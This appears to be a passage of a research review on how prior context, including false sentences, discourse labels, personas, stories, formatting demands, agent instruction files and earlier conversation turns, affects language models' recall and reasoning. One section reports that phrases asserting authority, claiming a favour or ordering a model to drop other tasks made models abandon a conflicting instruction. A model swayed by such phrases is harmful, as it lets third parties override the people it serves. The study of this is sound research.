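Jeripity Venkata did not limit the test to facts that the models knew. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the bare questions correctly (first column), so the other figures may include cases where a model adopted a false answer to a question it would have got wrong anyway. The study separates known from unknown facts in one condition, where a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer ("You said ...") and then gave the false sentence. In that condition, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly, and Claude did so on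 93.2% of its 234, which suggests that a single sentence can displace knowledge these models had just expressed.

It is less clear whether this is a failure. Nobody told the model that the sentence might be false, and a user who names a film's director and then asks who directed it may want the answer from the sentence. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time.

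After Claude had given its own answer in an earlier turn, it adopted the false one 85.1% of the time overall, down from 99.1%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Being able to copy the correct name from the prompt does not seem to explain the drop, because the single-message reminder also contained the name and GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time. Either the answer has to appear as the model's own turn, or the phrase "New source disagrees" made the model more cautious. The study has no condition that separates these two explanations.

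### Why well-known facts resist better

Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In the two-turn conversation, Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of the obscure facts and 71.7% of the well-known ones. Each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 cut the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results give 94.6% for the obscure facts and 71.0% for the well-known ones.

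Cheng and colleagues had already found the same trend. When a passage contradicted them, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B kept their own answer for nearly 80% of the most popular subjects, almost twice the rate for the least popular. This may be because models see popular facts more often in training and so store them more strongly. The correct answer would then have a higher logit, and a competing answer from the prompt would need more support to exceed it.

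Popularity also affects whether a model has learned a fact. In the single-message condition, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Part of the trend with popularity could therefore come from obscure facts that the model never learned. The other models showed no significant difference, but they adopted the false answer so often in that condition that any difference would have to be small.

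When only the false sentence came before the question, popularity hardly mattered for any model except Llama. Claude adopted the false answer for 100% of the obscure facts and 98.7% of the well-known ones. Memory strength seems to matter much more once something in the prompt has brought up the stored answer or raised doubt about the new one.

### What an instruction restores

Telling a model to use its own knowledge had the largest effect in the study. The share of false answers fell from 100% to between 6% and 12% for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and to 51% and 71% for Llama and DeepSeek. The false sentence was still in the prompt, so its presence alone was not enough to make the first three models follow it.

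The fall in false answers does not directly measure how much knowledge the instruction recovered, because the headline percentages apparently leave out responses that matched neither the false sentence nor the stored answer. The study's figures by popularity imply that Claude gave the false answer to 5 of the 100 questions, but its headline rate is 7.6%, which is 5 out of 66. That leaves 34 unmatched responses from Claude, and the same arithmetic gives 18 from GPT-5.5 and 49 from Gemini. Some may be scoring errors, because the scoring ignored words of fewer than six letters and so could miss short surnames. Others may be refusals or other answers.

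### Whether any passage suppresses knowledge

Jeripity Venkata claims more broadly that the mere presence of context suppresses stored knowledge, even when the context is irrelevant. The study did not test this, because every passage it used contradicted the stored answer. The claim relies on Cheng and colleagues, whom the paper cites as finding that models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases across three domains of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues report that figure only for scientific knowledge. They also call suppression universal, but o1-preview rarely chose "unknown" after irrelevant documents, and lucky guesses in the original filter might explain some of the cases in which it did. A small effect in every model remains possible, but this result is evidence against a large one.

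The paper also cites two mechanisms from earlier work on models that answer from documents. In one, attention heads that should copy information from the document fail to retain it. In the other, feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the document. Both would make a model rely on what it learned in training rather than on the passage. That is the opposite of suppression, so these mechanisms cannot explain why a model fails to use a fact it learned in training.

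Some added text improves recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about factual questions and extracted the facts it mentioned. They removed any statement that linked an answer to the question, then gave the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning switched off. For comparison, they gave it dummy text of similar length that repeated that the context contained no factual information.

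The model did considerably better with the facts than with the dummy text, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, and named the seventh king when given the dummy text. Copying can explain part of the benefit, since some of the facts mentioned the correct answer without linking it to the question. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

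Even meaningless text can help if it comes after the question. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with switching reasoning off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model apparently used the extra tokens for further computation. On the first set, the gain declined once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

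These results show that added text does not always impair recall, but they are not direct evidence about early context, because the facts and the filler both came after the question. Because of the causal mask, the model could not use filler placed before the question for extra computation on it in the same way. The facts were also unusually well suited to the question, because the model had produced them while trying to answer it. Related text can also impair recall. When the model's reasoning contained at least one false fact, its final answer was correct 26.4% of the time on the first set, compared with 41.4% when all the facts were true. Part of that gap arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

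### Possible causes of the unused knowledge

If a model answers a question correctly both without a passage and with one under a different instruction, it has not lost the relevant knowledge. The most natural explanation for much of the behaviour is that the passage changes how the model interprets the task. This especially fits how often models choose "unknown" and how much their answers change when they are told which source to use.

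This behaviour does not establish the cause, though, because an instruction can change several things inside a model at once. The instruction "Use your own knowledge" might change which task the model infers, but it might also reduce attention to the passage or prompt an extra step of recall. A recovered answer also does not show that the fact was in the hidden states when the model failed, so recall may have been blocked. Output competition plausibly contributes when a false sentence names a rival answer, since the model can copy that name directly, but it explains a choice of "unknown" less well.

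The wording and labels around a passage may matter as much as its content, and behavioural tests can vary the wording and labels for any model. Testing whether attention to the passage switches off recall means intervening on attention heads, which requires access to the model's weights. Outside researchers do not have that access for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models whose answers changed most when the instruction changed.

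## Effects of a persona, story or label placed before the task

### The same false answer under different labels

Experimenters can change a label by swapping one word and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, did this with 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten answer options. For each question, they picked one wrong option and opened the prompt with a sentence such as "Reference: The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option. Other versions of the prompt used a different label or none. They counted how often the model chose that wrong option.

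| Model | Correct without the false answer | False answer chosen: no label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 chose the false answer 80.2% of the time with the label "Reference:". Zhu and colleagues report that the rate differed by 56 to 84 percentage points between each model's highest and lowest labels. They did not test the same labels on every model, but they tested "Instruction:" and "Example:" on all four, and the gap between those two ranges from 53 to 84 points.

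GPT-5.5 clearly failed to use knowledge it had. Under the label "Instruction:", it avoided the false answer on only 4.4% of the questions. Even if all of those were questions it got right unaided, it still gave the false answer to about 95% of the questions in that group. The label "Example:" removed most of this effect. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 11.4% of the time, compared with about 2% expected from its ordinary errors, so the sentence still had some influence. Qwen's rate was 7.8%, close to the roughly 6% expected from its ordinary errors.

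These results favour the explanation that the label changes how the model interprets the task. The prompts are almost the same length and contain the same false answer in the same place, so dilution and contextual entrainment should be about equal under every label. The main difference is the apparent purpose of the labelled sentence. An instruction or a reference plausibly bears on the question, while an example could concern some other question. A model that chooses the false option under "Instruction:" may simply be following the instruction.

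Combining two labels further supported this explanation. GPT-5.5 chose the false answer 82.6% of the time in a new run with "Reference:", but only 28.2% of the time when the whole labelled sentence was placed inside an "Example:". The word "Reference" therefore does not trigger acceptance by itself. The explanation fits Llama less well. Llama chose the false answer most often, 88.4% of the time, with "Zorple:", an invented word that gives the sentence no purpose. Perhaps anything that looks like a label makes the sentence more prominent for that model.

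Shortened reasoning is an unlikely cause, at least in Qwen, because the label changed which answer the model favoured before it wrote anything. Zhu and colleagues found that the false option's log-probability at that point was, on average, 9.2 higher than the correct option's under "Instruction:" and 5.7 lower under "Example:". Attention competition remains possible, since the label could change how much attention the false answer later receives. This change in attention might be how the model carries out the changed reading.

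The effect also depends on how easily the model can reuse the sentence. When the false answer was in a short background passage, the gap between the "Reference:" and "Example:" labels shrank to 16 points for GPT-5.5. On arithmetic word problems, a false earlier solution never led the model to give the false answer.

### Meaningful openings compared with nonsense

Zhu and colleagues compared labels with one another and with an empty baseline, but not with neutral filler. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) included a neutral filler control in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They gave five open models, from Mistral-7B to Kimi-K2, two contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that remote work reduces it. They put a short phrase before the second instruction, for example "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please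 help me now with:". The control replaced this phrase with nonsense Latin of similar length.

With no phrase added, the models tried to satisfy both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. Meaningful phrases made all five models more likely to follow only the second instruction, by 43% to 233% compared with nonsense phrases. The 43% increase, for one of the Qwen models, was apparently a rise from about 42% to 60% of cases. The ten most effective phrases, which claimed a favour in return, asserted authority or ordered the model to drop everything else, worked in 74% to 85% of cases, compared with fewer than 11% for the ten least effective.

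The nonsense also changed the models' responses, and the Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading. An experimenter who compares a persona only with an empty prompt could therefore mistake the effect of inserting any text for an effect of the persona. The test measures which instruction the models prioritise. It reveals little about their knowledge, since they could easily carry out either instruction.

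### A familiar name for a game with changed rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, also used a flipped version in which the words "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so that mutual defection costs one year each. A player who chooses based on the consequences should therefore choose the opposite word in the flipped version.

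Ong ran each version 20 times with GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, an open model, and recorded the first move. The table gives the share of runs in which the model defected, first under the standard rules and then under the flipped ones.

| Model | Opening names the "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" | Opening says "a game" | Neutral wording throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
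| GPT-4o, answer only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answer only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

The first two wordings differ only in whether the opening sentence names the game. When Ong removed the name, GPT-4o without reasoning adapted to the flipped rules in 14 of 20 runs, whereas it never adapted with the name present. A few words cannot have diluted its attention much. With the name present, "tit for tat", a well-known strategy for this game that starts by cooperating, appeared in both models' reasoning. The opening had brought stored knowledge into use, which is close to the opposite of blocking recall, and the models followed that knowledge instead of the rules in the prompt.

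With neutral wording, which called the choices X and Y, both models responded strongly to the rules, so they were able to use the rules. But Ong also replaced years in prison with dollars and the "game" with a "competition", so the improvement may not come entirely from dropping "cooperate" and "defect". Some of the presumption also remained, since GPT-4o still described one of the neutral choices as cooperation.

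Reasoning did not reliably help. With the opening "a game", GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs when it reasoned first and in 14 when it did not, although the difference is uncertain with samples this small. In one of those runs, it correctly restated the outcomes when both players chose the same option, but wrote that a lone defector would go free, as in the standard game. Both models are now old, and Ong did not test models trained to reason at length.

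### Three stories with the same structure

A story can have a similar influence over a longer task. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games around the same sequence of decisions. The player investigates a disease outbreak on an island in one game, a computer fault at a company in another, and a diamond theft in a mansion in the third. Each game has four stages and six locations, and at every turn the player can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move.

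Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and the open OpenAI model GPT-OSS-120B played the games under ten personas, such as a careful reader or a sociable learner, for a total of 1,890 sessions. Each persona's description stayed the same in all three games, but the models' behaviour changed from game to game. Talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease game, 18% in the mansion game and 6% in the computer game, where reading made up 58%. The computer game has five characters and the others have seven, but that could explain only a small part of the gap.

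The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Explicit orders did not remove the story's influence. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, the share of that type usually rose, but it still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. An order to run tests had no effect in the mansion detective story. Wang and colleagues suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its limit, but tests made up only about 19% of GPT-4o's actions there, so the game may instead have offered too few opportunities to test.

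Within a single game, success rates still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. To find out whether the personas' effects carried over to other games, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the persona from behaviour in one game and tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, barely above chance. This probably understates how much carried over, because the classifier seems to have mistaken the effect of the story for a persona. After training on the computer game, where agents rarely talked, it labelled 97% of the sessions in the disease game as the sociable persona.

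A persona affected GPT-4o's behaviour more consistently across stories when its wording was concrete. When Wang and colleagues replaced "conversation" and "discussion" in the sociable persona with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", the correlation between GPT-4o's behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The story's effect did not depend on such verbal cues. When they renamed the four actions as codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, GPT-4o talked even more in the disease game, up from 31% of actions to 52%.

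A changed reading of the task explains this well, because an outbreak suggests interviewing people and a computer fault suggests reading logs. Whether the stories did any harm is less clear. In the disease game, GPT-4o succeeded less often in sessions with more talking, but Llama succeeded slightly more often. Agents that are stuck may also question more people, which would produce a negative correlation between talking and success even if talking were useful. Wang and colleagues did not test a neutral story or a version without a persona, so their results cannot establish suppression relative to the bare task. They also measured choices and success, not whether the models could recall particular facts.

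### Expert roles, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, compared models' performance with and without a persona. They proposed three criteria for how personas should affect performance. A model given a relevant expert persona should do at least as well as it does without one. Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, should make no difference. Relevant details, such as level of education, should shift performance in the direction they imply. They tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering factual questions, logic and mathematics.

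Expert personas met the first criterion in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, often by making no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the best performers, improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when the persona was an expert in the question's specific field. With very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

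Names and colours hurt performance more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested twelve names and six colours and compared the worst of each set with no persona. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and whether the detail was a name or a colour, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. In a small share of tasks, even the worst name or colour did better than no persona.

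Picking the worst result exaggerates how often irrelevant details do harm. Suppose names have no effect and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck. At least one of twelve independent comparisons would then show such a drop in 26% of tasks. The real figure is probably lower because the comparisons used the same questions and so were not independent. Chance is still a poor explanation for a drop of almost 30 points, as every task had at least 200 questions. A separate regression across models and tasks also found that irrelevant personas significantly lowered performance.

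A person's favourite colour doesn't indicate what they know, so answering in role does not explain such a drop. Loss of knowledge doesn't explain it either, since the same model did better on the same questions without the colour. Part of the drop could come from scoring. The software searched each response for an answer in a fixed pattern, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the persona changed how the model wrote it.

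The experiment had no neutral filler text to control for length, but a sentence about a colour is about as long as one about expertise. More specialised expert personas raised performance on average, while names and colours lowered it, so length alone cannot explain both results. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, an instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes brought performance closer to its level without a persona, but such instructions lowered performance in smaller models. The result for the larger models is consistent with the irrelevant attributes having changed how those models interpreted the task.

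Education is different because a model told that it is uneducated may be playing the role correctly when it gets a physics question wrong. Each step up in education, from none to graduate level, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. The models apparently gave most of the answers they knew, whatever the persona's level of education.

Later studies of expert roles report less favourable results on tasks that depend on recalling facts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert persona it tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The shortest persona lowered it least, so persona length may have contributed as well as the role. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), specialised expert roles raised the average rating for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered readability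 from 4.90 to 4.55. The accuracy rating barely changed, from about 4.05 to 4.00. The roles therefore seem to have changed the style of the answers while leaving the underlying knowledge largely intact.

### Demands about the form of the answer

Formatting instructions give the model a second task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined questions from standard tests with instructions such as writing in capital letters or ending with a set phrase. The instruction came before the question, and a reminder to follow it came after. The table shows accuracy without and with the instruction.

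| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| GSM8K (one arithmetic problem) | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

Recall of simple facts hardly changed, which is evidence against a general loss of access to knowledge. The drop of 6 to 10 percentage points on MMLU is harder to interpret because of how Mittal scored the answers. For TriviaQA, the software accepted the right name anywhere in the response, regardless of case. For MMLU, it looked for the phrase "The answer is" with a letter and otherwise took the first capital letter from A to D. It could therefore score a response in capitals that began "BASED ON" as a choice of B. Demands about letter case made up 2 of the 15 types, or 13% of the prompts,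 so such errors could account for a good part of the drop.

Mittal also reports that a formatting demand cut o4-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%. However, the 93% is for single problems without the demand, and the 27% is for three problems at once with the demand. Mittal gives no accuracy for three problems without the demand, so its effect can't be separated from that of adding problems. The like-for-like figures are the 93.3% and 85.9% in the table. With five problems and the demand, o4-mini scored 53.7%, about twice its score with three, whereas steadily growing interference would have lowered the score.

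The scoring may have contributed here too, because it used only the last number in the response. Mittal also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and for a reasoning model such as o4-mini that limit also covers hidden reasoning. Some demands may have left less room to work out the answer, which would be a form of shortened reasoning. A fair test would need neutral filler in place of the demand, a higher limit and a record of how long the model reasoned.

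Most of Mittal's experiments concern the reverse effect, in which the task interferes with compliance with the demand. Adding five arithmetic problems after a formatting demand cut o4-mini's compliance from 86.1% to 66.7%. Compliance fell most for demands that applied at the end of the response.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

Coding agents use a language model to edit software with little supervision. Developers often give them a file of project instructions, commonly named AGENTS.md, to read before every task. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested such files on changes that developers had made to real projects. A Claude agent attempted 15 tasks and a Codex agent, from OpenAI, attempted 17. Each worked without the file, with the whole file always in the prompt, and with reference pages to consult on demand. The experimenters ran every combination three times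 and checked the code with hidden tests.

The way the agents received the instructions changed success rates by at most 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. With only 45 to 51 runs per condition and agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they could not write the required code, not because they lacked information about the project. The experiment also had no file of neutral text, so it cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of their length.

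*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the files' instructions closely and did more testing and exploration, but did not perform significantly better. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes the same experiment more negatively, saying that success was generally lower and costs were more than 20% higher. The extra cost is consistent with agents doing the additional work they were instructed to do.

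## Experiments that keep or remove earlier conversation

Chat software normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so an experimenter can change the history without changing the latest request. In the basic design, the model does the same task once with the earlier turns in the prompt and once without them. Some experiments add a third version that replaces the earlier turns with a summary.

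If removing the earlier conversation raises accuracy, something in that conversation was lowering it. But deletion removes the conversation's subject matter, length, mistakes and format together, so almost any of the explanations could account for the improvement. The comparison is also harder to interpret if the task depends on something in the deleted turns.

### Switching tasks in mid-conversation

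Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *LLM Task Interference*. They gave four models a conversation consisting of one kind of task, then asked for a different kind. They built 15 such switches from five datasets, which covered news summaries, questions about tweets, the sentiment of film reviews, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. Every reply in the history was a reference answer, so the models' own mistakes could not contribute to the effect.

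The table shows how six earlier turns changed accuracy on the algebra questions. The figures are proportional changes, so a fall from 40% to 36% would count as −10%.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

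Some of these changes are very uncertain, and the error margins on GPT-3.5's two losses are about as large as the losses. When film reviews were the final task, no switch changed accuracy by more than 3%, except that Llama lost 5% after algebra. An unrelated history was therefore not always harmful, even for these old models.

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of sensitivity that does not require correct answers:

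$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(r^*\mid u)}{P(r^*\mid u,h)}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the new request, $h$ is the history and $r^*$ is the model's response to the request alone. A positive value means the history makes that response less likely. The value is a poor guide to accuracy. Llama's highest value in the algebra tests, 31.5, came after a history that was also algebra, and its accuracy fell by only 1%. In a long response, small drops in the probability of many tokens can add up to a large value. Gupta and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy losses from how different the two tasks were, but found only a weak correlation.

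### Hard problems after irrelevant text

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and early text can change how much they write. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They presented each problem in four ways: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, as the second request in a conversation after a different problem, and in a single message with another problem. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

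| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second request | Two problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
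| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |

All five models reasoned 14% to 51% less after the Shakespeare text. The more a model's reasoning shrank, the more accuracy it lost, from Gemini to GPT-OSS. Every version allowed 80,000 tokens of reasoning, so a lack of space cannot explain this. With 400 problems, though, accuracy drops of two or three points could easily be chance. The version with two problems also tests something different, because the second problem is a task to solve and not just earlier text.

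On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare text, and its reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711. Gemini's reasoning was 74% shorter when a question came second in a conversation, but its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%, so much of the omitted reasoning was apparently unnecessary for those questions. Consistent with this, when Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on Gemma and GPT-OSS, the Shakespeare text reduced performance mainly on the medium and hard problems.

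On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, just a few hundred irrelevant tokens cut Qwen's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions cut it by about half. The subject of the text mattered little. When olympiad lemmas and proofs replaced the Shakespeare, Qwen scored 68.0% and GPT-OSS 63.5%, almost the same as with Shakespeare, and both reasoned slightly less. If the text did harm by resembling the problem and drawing attention away from it, the lemmas should have done more harm than the plays.

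### Less checking

Qwen3-32B reasoned less on MATH-500 when irrelevant text came before the problem, and most of the reduction came after it had found a candidate answer. It first stated a candidate answer after 797 tokens without the irrelevant text and 698 with it. It then wrote 2,624 more tokens without the text and 1,677 with it. The model would normally have spent many of the missing tokens checking its answer.

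The reasoning might have been shorter because it had gone differently from the start. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them with and without irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" much less often when the irrelevant text was present. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text made the model stop sooner.

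The model also reported more confidence in the same reasoning when irrelevant text was present. For reasoning it had produced after such text, it chose the top confidence rating 41% of the time without the text and 85% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. Overconfidence could explain why the model stopped checking, although its stated confidence may not reflect what makes it stop.

Less checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% with the plays removed, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone. Some of its errors were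 presumably already in the reasoning it continued.

Rodionov and colleagues further trained Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on problems often preceded by irrelevant text. This reduced the effect of earlier conversation on the length of the model's reasoning, but not on its accuracy. Before the training, 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation shortened its reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,611 and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. Afterwards, the same conversation shortened its reasoning only from 2,869 tokens to 2,606, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. In this model at least, the early text seems to have made the reasoning worse as well as shorter.

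Asking for maximum effort gave a similar result. With this request, GPT-OSS wrote 14% more after the Shakespeare, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Qwen wrote slightly less, and its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%.

Rodionov and colleagues made no measurements inside the models that could show why the reasoning became shorter. Attention competition might itself cause a model to stop early.

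### Failed attempts in the prompt

Earlier text can also mislead a model about how to solve a problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and asked the model to verify them before writing its own answer. They tested 11 models on eight tasks. They used questions that three strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and took the wrong solutions from those models. The table gives accuracy for six of the 11 models on 21 contest mathematics questions and 132 science questions. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 and Gemini only on mathematics.

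| Model | Mathematics: no draft → one wrong draft | Science: no draft → one → two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% → 99.4% | |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% → 84.8% | |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% → 65.5% | 66.8% → 49.4% → 37.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% → 48.5% | 58.2% → 35.7% → 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% → 20.5% | 47.0% → 16.9% → 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% → 36.9% | 57.6% → 34.2% → 23.3% |

The length of the drafts cannot explain these losses, because correct drafts generally improved performance. Asking the models to verify the draft may explain some of them. In a version that apparently left out this request, GPT-OSS-20B scored 42.3% on the mathematics questions with a wrong draft, twice its score with the request. Other models' scores on those questions changed much less, and some models did worse on the science questions without the request.

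To find out whether the new errors resembled the old ones, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, suppose the failed draft is 6 × 4 − 2 + 1, which makes 23. The correct solution 6 × 4 × (2 − 1) keeps the branch 6 × 4, so it is closer to the draft than a solution that starts by combining 6 and 2.

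When the prompt included a failed draft, the models' solutions were more similar to that draft than the solutions they wrote without seeing it. This suggests that the models reused parts of the draft's method, since distraction or less checking alone would not be expected to make the solutions resemble the draft. But similarity is not in itself an error, because a good solution can share steps with a bad one.

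Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, when the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong and that the model should not copy its answer. Solutions to the number puzzle also stayed closer to the draft. This is possibly because the warning applied to the draft as a whole and did not identify the wrong step, so the model could discard the final answer and still follow the reasoning that led to it. Checking the draft may even strengthen its influence, because the model copies parts of it into its own reasoning. In the label experiments, by contrast, calling a false answer an "example" removed most of its effect on GPT-5.5, perhaps because the model only had to ignore a single answer.

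Cheng and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The two Nemotron models came close to their normal accuracy or exceeded it, while GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than normal. These cases probably favour easier questions, so they likely overstate the recovery. That makes GPT-OSS-20B's remaining loss of accuracy more convincing.

Removing the bad material helped more consistently than labelling it. In one method, the model first devised a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the parts of the draft that seemed correct and useful. This raised Nemotron-32B's score on the mathematics questions from 65.5% to 92.0%, above the 80.4% it scored with no draft. The method gave the model at least one extra attempt at the problem, which may account for part of the gain. GPT-OSS-20B's score rose to 45.8%, still well below its normal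 58.6%.

Another approach was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error. On one set of contest questions, this raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. Accuracy without a draft was 51.9%. The gains on three other sets were between 2 and 7 percentage points, and the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

### One task spread over several messages

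*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model its instructions bit by bit, as people often do, with giving it the whole task at once. The comparison covers 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool calls, and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

They also tested interruptions. In one example, a customer is buying four bags and the correct total is $300. The user suggests buying two bags instead, then either rejects the idea, which leaves the correct total at $300, or accepts it, which changes it to $150. In a neutral version, the user asks two clarifying questions and the correct total stays at $300.

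| How the model received the task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| Over several messages, with two neutral clarifications | 51.0% |
| Over several messages, with a change suggested and accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several messages, with a change suggested and rejected | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several messages therefore lowered scores by 36.3 points by itself. Neutral clarification lowered them by a further 4.4 points, and a rejected suggestion by 8.1, or 3.6 more than the clarification. The tasks with an accepted change were not much harder in themselves, since the models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the changed task directly.

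The 36.3-point loss varied by subject. Averaging the published scores gives a loss of 12 points for coding, 29 for mathematics, 49 for tool calls and 53 for database queries. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4-Flash kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-message version of the coding tasks, but scored between 31% and 77% on the other three subjects.

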